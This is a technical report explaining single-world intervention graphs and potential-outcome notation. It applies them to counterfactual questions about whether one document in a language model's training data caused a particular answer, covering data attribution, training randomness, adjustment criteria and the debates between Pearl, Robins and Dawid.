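# Single-world intervention graphs and what a language model would have output under different training data

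## Background: counterfactual questions about training data

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, and people often want to know how one piece of that text affected it. Suppose someone asks a model when the bridge in a small town opened, and it answers "1931", the date given on a local history page in its training data. What would the model have answered if that page had not been in the data? This question is counterfactual because it concerns a training run that never took place. Single-world intervention graphs, a notation from the statistics of cause and effect, can be used to state this question exactly. Each hypothetical change gets its own graph, in which the changed variable is split in two.

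Researchers in several areas ask questions of this form. Data attribution researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) considers how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed an example, partly to find mislabelled data. Memorisation researchers ask how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text, a question that *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister et al., 2024) connects with copyright and data protection. Privacy researchers study membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a finished model whether a given record was in its training set. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) points to data protection authorities that want to know whether a trained model may itself count as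 personal data, and to lawsuits over what went into training sets.

### From documents to an answer

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides machine learning into three steps: choosing the training data, running a learning algorithm on them, and evaluating the resulting model.

A developer chooses the training data using a curation policy, L, which is a set of rules for which sites to collect, which pages to filter out, and how much code to mix in with the prose. This policy determines whether the data includes the bridge page (A = 1) or not (A = 0), as well as what else the data includes.

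The training program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts from random weights. The weights, θ, are the learned numbers that make up the model. At each step the program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the current weights predict each next token, and shifts the weights a little so as to reduce the error:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here Bₜ is the batch at step t, ℓ is the error or "loss", ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Each update starts from the weights produced by all the earlier batches, so the bridge page's effect on the model depends on what came before it, and later batches can overwrite that effect. Lesci and colleagues measured such effects in Pythia, a family of open models. Each group of batches left a detectable trace just after training on it. By the end of the first pass through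 the data, many of those traces were too weak to detect, and the strongest came from the last groups.

The program needs random numbers for the initial weights and for the order of the text. It gets them from a recorded number, the seed S, which a generator expands into as many random-looking numbers as the run requires. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published a run in which all of this can be inspected. One generator picks which source (web, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, another shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and slices the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The stream depends on the seed and the corpus, not on the machines. Removing one page from the stream moves up the text after it, so later windows begin and end in different places.

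In ordinary training, the same seed and corpus produce slightly different weights on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add up long sums in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues force all hardware to use the same order of operations. This slows training somewhat, but it lets anyone replay a step of the run on an ordinary machine and get the same result to the last bit.

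The seed has very little effect on the average loss, but it can change individual answers considerably. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports runs of a model with 300 million weights in which the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied. Varying only one of them produced nearly as much spread. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size and the same data throughout. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outlying runs. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers at the end of training was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs can therefore be equally good overall and still answer the same question differently. The largest of these models had 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards,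 and the agreement figure may not carry over to large models.

After training, the weights and the prompt determine a probability for each possible next token. A sampler usually draws from those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt with "1931" on one run and "1934" on another.

The bridge page and every other document in the corpus can affect the answer only through the weights, θ. In this sense the weights are a single artefact shared by millions of documents, whereas each patient in a drug trial has a separate body.

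### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe a causal question in terms of units, which receive treatments and have outcomes. For the bridge question, a natural unit is a whole training run. The treatment is including the page in the training set, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the finished model answers "1931" and 0 otherwise. Each run has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the value Y would take with the page, and Y(0), the value Y would take without the page. The effect of the page on that run is Y(1) − Y(0).

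The unit in Even and colleagues' work is a single document, and the outcome is a score that an attacker computes from the finished model's predictions on that document. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses the same notation, with a whole stage of training as the treatment.

The trouble is that a run either had the page or didn't. Imagine four runs:

| Training run | Page included (A) | Y(1) | Y(0) |
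|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 2 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ? | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | ? |

Half of the potential outcomes in the table are always missing, because we can observe only one for each unit. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example of how easily people miss this. Someone has a headache, takes nothing, and the headache stays. Later they take an aspirin and it goes away. The person before and the person after are two different units, each with one outcome unobserved, so this doesn't show both potential outcomes for either one. The headache might have gone away anyway. Similarly, if someone trains a second model without the bridge page, using a fresh seed, and compares it with the first, the second run adds a new row to the table rather than filling the gap in the first.

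Because individual effects cannot be observed, most work in causal inference estimates averages, especially the average effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all the units studied.

### Causal graphs

Averages can also mislead. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, begin with the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. Raising a toy's price ought to lower its sales, but in the data the line relating the two is almost flat and, if anything, slopes slightly upwards. They explain that other things affect both price and sales. A well-known brand, for instance, sells more cars at any given price and can charge more.

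A causal graph represents this with three variables and arrows from causes to effects: brand → price, brand → sales, and price → sales. Brand is a common cause of price and sales. If the arrow from price to sales were removed, so that price had no effect on sales, the two would still be associated through the path price ← brand → sales. With only these three variables, that association would disappear among cars of the same brand.

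The rule behind this is called d-separation, and it works by checking every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path through a middle variable M can take one of these shapes:

- X → M → Y, a chain. The path is open, and conditioning on M (looking only at cases with the same value of M) blocks it.
- X ← M → Y, a fork, as with brand. Again the path is open until one conditions on M.
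- X → M ← Y, a collider. This path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on M, or on something that M affects, opens it.

A longer path is blocked if it is blocked at any point. If conditioning on a set of variables blocks every path between X and Y, the set d-separates them, and the graph implies that X and Y are independent given that set.

All of these shapes occur in training. Inclusion → weights → answer is a chain, so if someone already knows the exact weights, learning whether the bridge page was in the corpus doesn't help them predict the answer. Inclusion and seed both affect the weights, so the weights are a collider. Even if a developer picks the seed independently of the corpus, seed and inclusion can be statistically dependent among runs that ended in the same weights. The curation policy is a fork. A developer who seeks out local history sites will pick up the bridge page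 along with a dozen other pages that repeat its date. Across many developers, models trained on the page would therefore answer "1931" more often than models trained without it, even if the page itself had no effect on the answer.

### From a question to an estimate

Lesci and colleagues divide causal work into three steps. The first is to define the estimand, the exact quantity one wants, such as the average effect of the bridge page over training runs. The second is identification, which means showing that, under stated assumptions, one could compute this quantity from the distribution of observable data. The third is to choose an estimator, a procedure that approximates the quantity from a finite sample.

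Identification usually requires four assumptions. Consistency means that if the treatment was a, the observed outcome equals Y(a). No interference means that a unit's outcome does not depend on the treatments of other units. Exchangeability means that the treatment a unit received is independent of its potential outcomes, possibly after conditioning on measured variables. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* also lists this assumption under the names ignorability and unconfoundedness. Overlap, or positivity, means that every kind of unit had some chance of receiving each treatment.

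Here is how they combine. No interference allows us to write Y(1) for a run without listing what happened in all the other runs. Take the runs that had the page and whose developers followed the policy l. By consistency their observed answers are values of Y(1), and by exchangeability given L they are typical of all runs under that policy:

E[Y | A = 1, L = l] = E[Y(1) | A = 1, L = l] = E[Y(1) | L = l]

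Overlap guarantees that there are such runs to look at. Averaging over policies, weighted by how common each one is, gives

E[Y(1)] = Σₗ E[Y | A = 1, L = l] · P(L = l)

and everything on the right-hand side is observable. The same steps give E[Y(0)]. A simple estimator replaces each mean with the average over the runs at hand.

When exchangeability fails, the estimated effect can be far from the true one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a harmful drug whose average effect is about −0.5. If a doctor knows each patient's individual effect and gives the drug only to those it won't hurt, the treated patients come out 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. If the doctor assigns the drug by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. A developer who controls the training set can likewise randomize which documents it includes, but an outsider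 has to take the corpus as it is. According to Even and colleagues, evaluators therefore tend to test membership attacks by comparing articles from before a model's training cutoff with articles published afterwards. The two groups differ in topic and style, so an attack can look successful just by picking up on those differences.

Mixing up the estimand and the estimator causes a different kind of confusion. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training images by their influence on an image classifier's prediction. The ranking changed when they measured the prediction by a raw output score instead of by its loss, and when they gave an image extra weight instead of removing it. The classifier was simple enough for them to compute each quantity exactly, so approximation error did not cause these changes. Two attribution methods that disagree may therefore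 be estimating different quantities.

### Averages over runs and one finished model

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 200 training runs, each with its own seed, so that 100 include the bridge page and 100 don't. If 70 models in the first group and 30 in the second answer "1931", the estimated average effect of the page is 40 percentage points. This is a good answer to a question about the training program and the corpus.

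But the person who asked about the bridge has one particular model in front of them. Would that model have answered "1931" anyway? Some runs without the page did, and the two percentages don't settle whether this run is one of those that would have. Ilyas and Engstrom draw the same line: attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and not how a specific model would have behaved. If f is the model's output after training on some altered dataset and f̂ is a prediction of it made from the dataset alone, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

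E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink the first part, but the second is the spread between runs on the same data, which no method that uses only the data can reduce. They propose holding the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness fixed, so that the spread is zero and the question about one model has a definite answer.

Even for claims about many training runs, the mean may be the wrong quantity to examine. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, and ask how that distribution shifts when an example is removed. In a small regression task, they found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A document like that would look unimportant in a comparison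 of averages, though it might determine what a particular model outputs.

Papers in this literature use "counterfactual" for both sorts of claim and do not always make clear which one they mean. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, is unusually explicit that it uses the word for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of examples, not for a counterfactual about an individual unit. Experiments that alter documents and retrain, like those in *Rewriting History* (2025), provide evidence for comparisons of that kind. Using this evidence to draw conclusions about the one model that answered "1931" requires further assumptions.

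## How a single-world intervention graph is built and read

Exchangeability means that the treatment X is independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). D-separation is a way to read independences off a causal graph, but an ordinary causal graph contains X and the outcome Y, not the potential outcomes. It therefore can't be used to check exchangeability directly. The statisticians Richardson and Robins solved this in *Single World Intervention Graphs* (2013) by redrawing the graph for each intervention so that the potential outcomes become nodes.

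### Splitting the treatment

Take the graph X → Y, where X records whether a patient takes a drug (1) or not (0), Y records whether the patient recovers, and nothing affects both. To draw the graph for a world in which everyone goes without the drug:

1. Split X into a random half and a fixed half. The random half keeps the name X and stands for what the patient would do if left alone. The fixed half is the constant x = 0.
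2. Give the random half every arrow that pointed into X, and the fixed half every arrow that pointed out of it.
3. Relabel every variable downstream of the fixed half as a potential outcome. Here Y becomes Y(0).

With a double bar between the two halves, the result is

X ‖ x = 0 → Y(0)

No arrow crosses the bar, and the random half has no incoming arrows because the original node had none. No path therefore connects X to Y(0), so the two are independent, written X ⊥ Y(0). Setting the drug to 1 instead gives X ‖ x = 1 → Y(1), so X ⊥ Y(1). Together, these two independences are exchangeability for this graph.

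Richardson (2022), in *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*, uses a story to explain how a patient can have a natural treatment and a different set treatment at once. A patient swallows a pill, so X = 1. The experimenter instantly gives the patient a harmless emetic, and the patient vomits up the pill before any of the drug reaches the blood. The experimenter has seen what the patient chose and can still observe Y(0). The random half has no outgoing arrows because the choice itself had no later effects.

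Now add a hidden common cause H, say the severity of the illness, with arrows H → X and H → Y. Splitting X gives

H → X ‖ x → Y(x), together with H → Y(x)

H keeps its plain name because it is not downstream of the treatment. The random half has inherited the arrow from H, so the path X ← H → Y(x) is open and exchangeability no longer follows. If researchers measure the common cause, in which case we can call it L, they can block the path by conditioning on it, and X ⊥ Y(x) | L. (In training, the curation policy takes this position.)

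D-separation works on these graphs as it does on ordinary ones, except that a path running through a fixed half is always blocked, because a constant cannot carry an association. A fixed half can still be the end of a path, and Richardson gives a use for this. In the chain X → M → Y, setting X to x gives x → M(x) → Y(x). Here M(x) separates x from Y(x), so the distribution of Y(x) among units with a given value of M(x) is the same whichever x the experimenter chose.

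### A separate graph for each intervention

The nodes of a single-world intervention graph (SWIG) are the variables as they would be under one particular intervention, so SWIGs drawn from the same causal graph for different interventions never have the same set of nodes. Both drug graphs contain X, but one has Y(0) where the other has Y(1).

Richardson and Robins deliberately kept Y(0) and Y(1) in separate graphs, because a graph containing both would require an assumption about how they are related in the same patient. Suppose a large randomized trial finds that half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing for anyone, or it might cure half the patients and stop the other half from recovering. The trial shows the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1), but not how they go together in the same patient, and a larger trial wouldn't help.

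To avoid drawing a new graph for every value of x, Richardson and Robins also define a template, X ‖ x → Y(x). Formally, a template is a function that takes a value of x and returns a graph. X, the first half of the split node, varies from patient to patient, while x, the second half, has the same value for everyone in the imagined population.

With several interventions there is also a choice of labels. In the chain A → B → C, suppose an experimenter sets both A and B. The 2013 construction gives

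A ‖ a → B(a) ‖ b → C(b)

C's label leaves out a because, once B is set, no directed path leads from a to C. This "ancestral" labelling assumes that C(a, b) = C(b) for every individual. Richardson and Robins (2023) describe weaker conventions in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*. Temporal labelling writes C(a, b) because an intervention might affect any later variable. A missing arrow from A to C then means only that A has no direct effect on C at the population level. Uniform labelling attaches (a, b) to every variable, even A, and so assumes no equalities. The distinction between individual and population effects matters if a treatment helps some people and harms equally many, since it can then leave the population's recovery rate unchanged.

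### From the split graph to observed data

So far the graphs only state independences among quantities that nobody fully observes. Two properties connect them with data.

Factorisation means that the joint distribution of the variables on the split graph breaks up according to its arrows, with the fixed halves ignored. For the simple drug graph,

P(X = x′, Y(x) = y) = P(X = x′) · P(Y(x) = y)

Modularity links this distribution to the observed one:

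P(Y(x) = y) = P(Y = y | X = x)

The left-hand side is the distribution of recovery if everyone received treatment x, and the right-hand side is the distribution among those who actually received it. Modularity needs no separate assumption, because it follows from factorisation and consistency in two steps:

P(Y(x) = y) = P(Y(x) = y | X = x)  (factorisation: X and Y(x) are independent)

= P(Y = y | X = x)  (consistency: if X = x, then Y(x) = Y)

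The first step involves only the imagined world, and the second introduces an observed outcome. No graph can connect potential outcomes to data without consistency.

In larger graphs the same thing happens one variable at a time. Each relabelled variable, given its parents on the split graph, has the distribution that the original variable had given its original parents, with the set values filled in. When L is a measured common cause this gives

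P(L = l, X = x′, Y(x) = y) = P(L = l) · P(X = x′ | L = l) · P(Y = y | L = l, X = x)

which Robins and his colleagues call the extended g-formula. The natural treatment x′ and the set treatment x need not match, so the formula covers people who took the drug in a world where they went without it.

Here is an invented example. Half of all patients are severely ill. Of these, 80% take the drug, compared with 20% of the mildly ill. Recovery rates are:

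| | Took the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 30% |
| Mildly ill | 90% | 70% |

Severely ill patients make up 80% of those who took the drug. If everyone who took it had gone without, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% would have recovered. This counterfactual about treated patients involves only one world, because it combines the natural treatment X with Y(0).

This question is easily confused with that of how many patients who took the drug *and recovered* would have recovered without it. For a treated patient, having recovered means Y(1) = 1, so the second question involves both Y(1) and Y(0), and no single-world graph contains both. The question about the one model that answered "1931" has the same form.

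### What to adjust for

The overall recovery rates in the example are misleading. Of those who took the drug, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% recovered, against 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62% of those who didn't, so the drug looks slightly harmful. The counterfactual adjustment criterion of Richardson and Robins tells us when conditioning on L removes this kind of bias. If the graph with X set to x implies X ⊥ Y(x) | L, then

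P(Y(x) = y) = Σₗ P(Y = y | L = l, X = x) · P(L = l)

This is the previous section's formula for averaging over curation policies, now with a graphical test for when it applies. It still requires overlap. In the example, it gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% if everyone took the drug and 50% if nobody did, so the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already given a test for the same purpose, the back-door criterion. To apply it, one deletes the arrows out of X, then checks that L d-separates X from Y in the remaining graph and that nothing in L is downstream of X. The test is valid, but Richardson and Robins point out that the reason it works isn't very clear. A graph with no arrows out of X represents a world in which X has no effect, so it isn't obvious why a separation in that graph should justify a formula for the effect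 of X. The ban on downstream variables also looks like an extra rule.

The split graph resolves both puzzles. X keeps its effect on Y through the fixed half, and the graph contains the independence that the formula needs. Variables downstream of treatment need no separate rule. Suppose L₁ is the common cause and L₂ is a follow-up test whose result depends on whether the patient recovered. On the template the test appears as L₂(x), the result the patient would get under treatment x. The template implies X ⊥ Y(x) | L₁ and X ⊥ Y(x) | L₁, L₂(x), but it does not imply X ⊥ Y(x) | L₁, L₂, where L₂ is the result the clinic recorded. The graph therefore does not justify adjusting for the recorded result. The two criteria agree in every case, so the split graph's contribution is to explain the rule.

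### Two models behind the same graph

Interpreting a graph requires a model, meaning a definite set of assumptions about the potential outcomes. Pearl usually starts from structural equations such as Y = f(X, ε), where the "error" ε stands for everything else that affects Y in a given unit. Setting X to 0 or 1 gives the potential outcomes Y(0) = f(0, ε) and Y(1) = f(1, ε), so a unit's error determines both. Pearl also assumes that the errors of different variables are independent, which for X → Y means that X is independent of the *pair* (Y(0), Y(1)).

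Robins had proposed a weaker model in 1986, under the name "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph", or FFRCISTG. The trees are event trees, which branch at each thing that might happen. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) shows how d-separation applies to this model. When every variable in the graph is assigned a value, each variable has a potential outcome with its parents set to their assigned values. The model assumes that these potential outcomes are independent of one another. This holds for every assignment of values, but the model assumes no independence between potential outcomes that belong to different assignments. For X → Y it requires X ⊥ Y(0) and X ⊥ Y(1) separately.

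Robins's model allows some cases that Pearl's rules out. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient: those who never recover, those whom the drug helps, those whom it hurts, and those who always recover. All the patients whom the drug helps or hurts take it, and no one else does. Half of the takers would recover with the drug, and half would recover without it, and the same is true of the non-takers. So X is independent of Y(0) and independent of Y(1), as Robins's model requires. But a patient's two potential outcomes together determine whether the patient takes the drug, which Pearl's assumption forbids. This makes no difference to estimating the average effect, since takers and non-takers recover equally often and the true average effect is zero.

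With more variables, the number of extra assumptions grows very quickly. Richardson counted how many free numbers are needed to describe the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes when every variable is binary and every earlier variable may affect every later one:

| Variables in the graph | No independence assumed | Robins's model | Independent errors | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
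| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 127 | 113 | 19 | 94 |
| 4 | 32,767 | 32,697 | 274 | 32,423 |

No randomized experiment on the variables in the graph can test the constraints in the last column, because each relates potential outcomes from different worlds. The assumption of independent errors is stronger than "no unmeasured confounding", another name for exchangeability given the measured variables. Yet Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, remark that statisticians new to causal models tend to find independent errors a mild assumption, since it resembles one they make in ordinary regression, and often regard no unmeasured confounding as extremely strong.

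What does a researcher get in return for the extra assumptions? Mainly, the ability to compute cross-world quantities. Richardson (2014), in *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)*, invented a study to show how this can go wrong. Some smokers, chosen at random, quit (X = 1). Researchers record blood pressure (M) after a year and heart disease (Y) after two. They want the direct effect of quitting, meaning the change in risk if a person quit but their blood pressure stayed where it would have been had they not quit:

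E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Y(1, M(0)) combines quitting in one world with the blood pressure from another, where the person didn't quit. If the errors are independent, one of Pearl's formulas gives its average from observed data. Quitting goes with a fall in risk from 0.25 to 0.21 in one blood-pressure group and a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 in the other. Those who didn't quit are split evenly between the groups, so the differences cancel and the formula gives a direct effect of zero.

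The imaginary researchers then run an experiment on animals in which they set both X and M. All four risks are exactly the same as before, but the true direct effect is 0.153. A hidden factor influences blood pressure only in those who don't quit, and heart disease only in those who do. It never affects both in the same world, so no experiment on X and M can detect it. But the direct effect combines the two worlds, so it depends on the hidden factor.

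Richardson built this case to make the formula fail, so it isn't evidence that such hidden factors are common. According to Richardson, Pearl's position is that researchers must be satisfied that there is no confounding before they use the formula. The critics also have a stake, since one of them devised the rival model, but the counts in the table are arithmetic. Someone who only wants averages under a single intervention doesn't need the extra constraints. Researchers can also draw a SWIG without choosing between the models, because every independence we read from it using d-separation holds under both.

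### Twin networks and a corrected example

Alexander Balke and Pearl had put potential outcomes on a graph in 1994 with their "twin network". It shows the actual world and one hypothetical world side by side, joined by shared error terms because the same unobserved circumstances hold in both. Twin networks can therefore address cross-world questions, which SWIGs leave out by design. But some variables in a twin network are related by definition, which can mislead a reader who relies on d-separation.

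Pearl himself ran into this in Example 11.3.3 of his textbook *Causality*. The graph has two treatments, X₀ and then X₁, an intermediate measurement Z, an outcome Y, and a hidden variable H. Its arrows are

X₀ → Z, H → Z, H → X₁, Z → X₁, Z → Y, X₁ → Y

Robins had a method for working out the effect of setting both treatments from observed data. In this example the method relies on the following independence:

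Y(x₀, x₁) ⊥ X₁ | Z, X₀ = x₀

In words, among units that received earlier treatment x₀ and have the same Z, the later treatment is independent of the potential outcome. Pearl concluded from his twin network that this independence does not hold, and therefore that a claim by Robins was false.

Richardson and Robins check it by splitting both treatments. X₀ becomes X₀ ‖ x₀, the measurement becomes Z(x₀), the later treatment becomes X₁(x₀) ‖ x₁, and the outcome becomes Y(x₀, x₁). The random half of the later treatment has no outgoing arrows, so any path from it to the outcome must begin by going backwards, to Z(x₀) or to H. Both routes then reach the outcome through Z(x₀), by its arrow into Y(x₀, x₁), and conditioning on Z(x₀) blocks them. Therefore

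Y(x₀, x₁) ⊥ X₁(x₀) | Z(x₀), X₀

This holds whatever value X₀ took, so it holds among units with X₀ = x₀. For those units, Z(x₀) = Z and X₁(x₀) = X₁ by consistency. Substituting these gives the independence that Pearl had denied.

The twin network gives the wrong answer here because it has separate nodes for the actual Z and the hypothetical Z(x₀, x₁). Conditioning on the actual Z leaves a path open through the hypothetical one. But when X₀ = x₀ the two are the same quantity, so conditioning on one also conditions on the other, and the path carries no information. Among units with X₀ ≠ x₀, the dependence can be real. Pearl was right that the independence doesn't hold for every value of X₀, but he wrongly concluded that it also fails for x₀. In 2008, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl added a preliminary step that deals with the problem. The statistician Philip Dawid, who isn't attached to either notation,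 accepts the correction.

Blocking every path guarantees independence. D-separation is called complete if, whenever a path is open, at least one distribution allowed by the model has the corresponding dependence. Richardson and Robins show that it is complete for SWIGs when the observed variables have a positive distribution, meaning that every combination of their values has a probability above zero. Under this condition, no variable on the split graph is a fixed function of the others.

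Without positivity, the graph may not show every independence. Suppose a clinic gives the drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else, so that X always equals L. Once L is known, X is a constant and is therefore independent of everything, including Y(x), even if the graph has a hidden common cause with arrows into both X and Y(x). This independence doesn't help estimate the drug's effect, because there are no untreated severe patients to compare with the treated ones. Even with positivity, completeness concerns the model as a whole, so an open path doesn't prove that two variables are dependent in the data at hand.

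### Doing without potential outcomes

Dawid would rather not have Y(0) and Y(1) at all. In Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the basic object is a regime, which is a way in which the treatment T comes about. An indicator F records the regime: F = 1 if someone imposes the treatment, F = 0 if someone withholds it, and F = ∅ if events take their ordinary course. F has no probability distribution, because a decision-maker chooses it. There is only one response, Y, whose distribution may differ between regimes. The simplest assumption that lets observed data guide a decision is

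Y ⊥ F | T

so that, given the treatment a person gets, it makes no difference to the distribution of Y whether someone imposed it. Averages under intervention then follow directly, with no need for a further appeal to consistency. For Dawid this is all that a decision requires, and he describes most of what people call causal inference as "assisted decision making". The impossibility of seeing both Y(0) and Y(1) is, in his view, a problem that the notation creates for itself. In his table comparing the two approaches, the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) has "no parallel" on his side.

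Richardson and Robins agree with Dawid about avoiding untestable assumptions. Their 2023 reply concentrates on T*, the treatment a person would have had without any intervention, which Dawid introduces to justify his graphs and later removes. They argue that T* has to stay, and give an example. A supplement maker finds that regular users have lower cholesterol, although the real reason is some hidden difference between users and non-users. It hires a company to run a trial and lets it be known that repeat business depends on confirming the result. The company alters the measuring software until the trial matches the earlier data. The distribution of Y given T is then the same in every regime, so Y ⊥ F | T holds, as it would in an honest trial with no confounding. Including T* in the model distinguishes the two situations. An unconfounded study also requires that, when the trial imposes a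 treatment, people who would have chosen the supplement have the same distribution of outcomes as people who wouldn't, and in the altered trial these distributions differ.

T* is the random half of the split node under another name. If one keeps it and drops the applied treatment T, Richardson and Robins show, Dawid's theory and the theory of SWIGs have the same structure and differ only in labels. They concede something in return. Their proofs don't need consistency for each individual. A version for distributions is enough:

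P(Y(x) = y, X = x) = P(Y = y, X = x)

They also correct their longer technical report of 2013, in which three stated results were false because a condition was too weak. For questions about averages, the choice between the two notations is largely a matter of taste. The choice matters more for a question that needs Y(0) and Y(1) together, because potential-outcome notation can at least express the question, even though a SWIG cannot answer it.

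Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, takes a position in between, developing a suggestion from the 2013 report. He keeps the split node, with a random half D and a fixed half Do, but reads the graph as a description of two distributions over the same variables: q₀ for the observed data and q₁ for the data under intervention. In the observed data, D and Do are always equal. Under intervention, Do takes the chosen value d, whatever the value of D. Consistency then means that q₀ and q₁ agree wherever D and Do have the same value, and the goal of any derivation is to reach an expression in which D and Do are equal.

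There are two ways of getting there. If the outcome is independent of D given L and Do, one can set D equal to d, which leads to the adjustment formula above. Or, if the outcome is independent of Do given D and some intermediate variable M, one can change Do to match D. This is useful when the common cause of treatment and outcome is hidden but the treatment acts only through M, and M has no hidden causes in common with either. The result is a well-known expression called the front-door formula:

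q₁(Y | Do = d) = Σₘ q₀(M = m | D = d) · Σ_d′ q₀(Y | D = d′, M = m) · q₀(D = d′)

The first factor describes how the treatment changes M. The inner sum gives the effect of M on the outcome, averaged over the treatments that people naturally take. The usual derivation, including the one in Richardson's 2022 lecture, uses a hypothetical second intervention that sets M. Bartels needs only the intervention that the question is about, which helps when it is unclear what setting M directly would mean. He presents the independence between the outcome and Do as new, though Richardson and Robins had read a closely related independence, one that does not condition on D, off the same graph in 2023.

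## The graph of a training run

A causal graph for the bridge page has to show what directly affects what in training. The unit is one training run by one developer, together with one answer from the finished model.

Nobody appears to have published a SWIG of a language model's training, so the graphs below are original to this report. Parts of such a graph do exist in earlier work. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, model a developer's data choices as treatments with potential outcomes, and Lesci and colleagues define memorisation in the same notation. Even and colleagues draw ordinary causal graphs in which each document is a unit. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) uses split graphs to alter a predictor's input features rather than its training data.

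### Variables and arrows

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| L | The developer's curation policy | None |
| A | Whether the bridge page is in the training set | L |
| R | The rest of the corpus | L |
| S | The seed | None |
| θ | The weights | A, R, S |
| Q | The prompt | None |
| N | The random draw used in sampling the answer | None |
| Y | 1 if the answer is "1931", otherwise 0 | θ, Q, N |

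As a graph, this is

L → A, L → R, A → θ, R → θ, S → θ, θ → Y, Q → Y, N → Y

The two arrows out of L cover the effects of many different curation rules. Frauen and colleagues point out, for example, that a filter for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, a filter designed around English may shift the mix of topics, and deduplication (removing repeated text) changes how often a fact appears. Any of these rules can affect both whether the bridge page gets into the training data and which similar pages get in with it.

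### Splitting inclusion

Splitting A by the usual steps gives the template

L → A ‖ a → θ(a) → Y(a)

together with L → R → θ(a), S → θ(a), Q → Y(a) and N → Y(a). Only the weights and the answer are downstream of the page, so only they get new labels:

| World | Unchanged variables | Fixed value | Relabelled variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page left out | L, A, R, S, Q, N | a = 0 | θ(0), Y(0) |
| Page put in | L, A, R, S, Q, N | a = 1 | θ(1), Y(1) |

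Here θ(0) is the complete set of weights that the run would have produced without the page, using the same seed and the same other documents.

Both worlds still contain A, the choice that the developer's pipeline made by itself. An engineer might delete a page just before training starts, after it has passed every filter and been logged as included, much like the patient who swallows a pill and then vomits it up. That run has A = 1, but its model gives the answer Y(0).

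The random half of A has no outgoing arrows, so any path from A to Y(a) must start by going backwards to L. From there it can only go through R to θ(a) and on to Y(a). Conditioning on L blocks this path, so

A ⊥ Y(a) | L

This is exchangeability for training data. Among developers who follow the same policy, some ended up with the bridge page and some didn't. If all of them had trained without it, the two groups' models would have output "1931" equally often.

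Conditioning on R, the rest of the corpus, blocks the same path, so in principle someone who knew R exactly could ignore the policy. But two developers practically never have the same billions of other documents. The comparison requires someone to deliberately train twice with the same R, once with the page and once without.

The template doesn't justify comparing only models with similar benchmark scores, because the page can affect a model's score, which makes the score like the clinic's follow-up test. For a single page, this adjustment would probably cause only a tiny error, but the error could be substantial for a large group of documents that improves the model's general ability.

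### Arrows that might be missing

This graph leaves out parts of real training, but not every omission matters. For example, a rich developer may curate differently and also train a larger model, so the graph would need a budget variable with arrows into both L and θ. The new path, A ← L ← budget → θ(a), still passes through L, so conditioning on L blocks it too. L only has to capture whatever connects the answer with the page's inclusion, not everything that affects the answer. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about a SWIG for clinical trials. The independences it needs would still hold if the patients' measured characteristics and their outcomes had a hidden common cause, and its graph is just the simplest of many that would work.

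Deduplication is harder to handle because its effect on the graph depends on the order in which the program processes the copies. If it keeps the bridge page and drops later copies, there is an arrow from A to R. Exchangeability given L still holds, but the page's effect now includes the effect of losing those copies. If the program processes another copy first and drops the bridge page, the arrow goes from R to A. Then the path A ← R → θ(a) → Y(a) is open however well we know the policy, and we would also need to condition on whether the corpus already held a copy.

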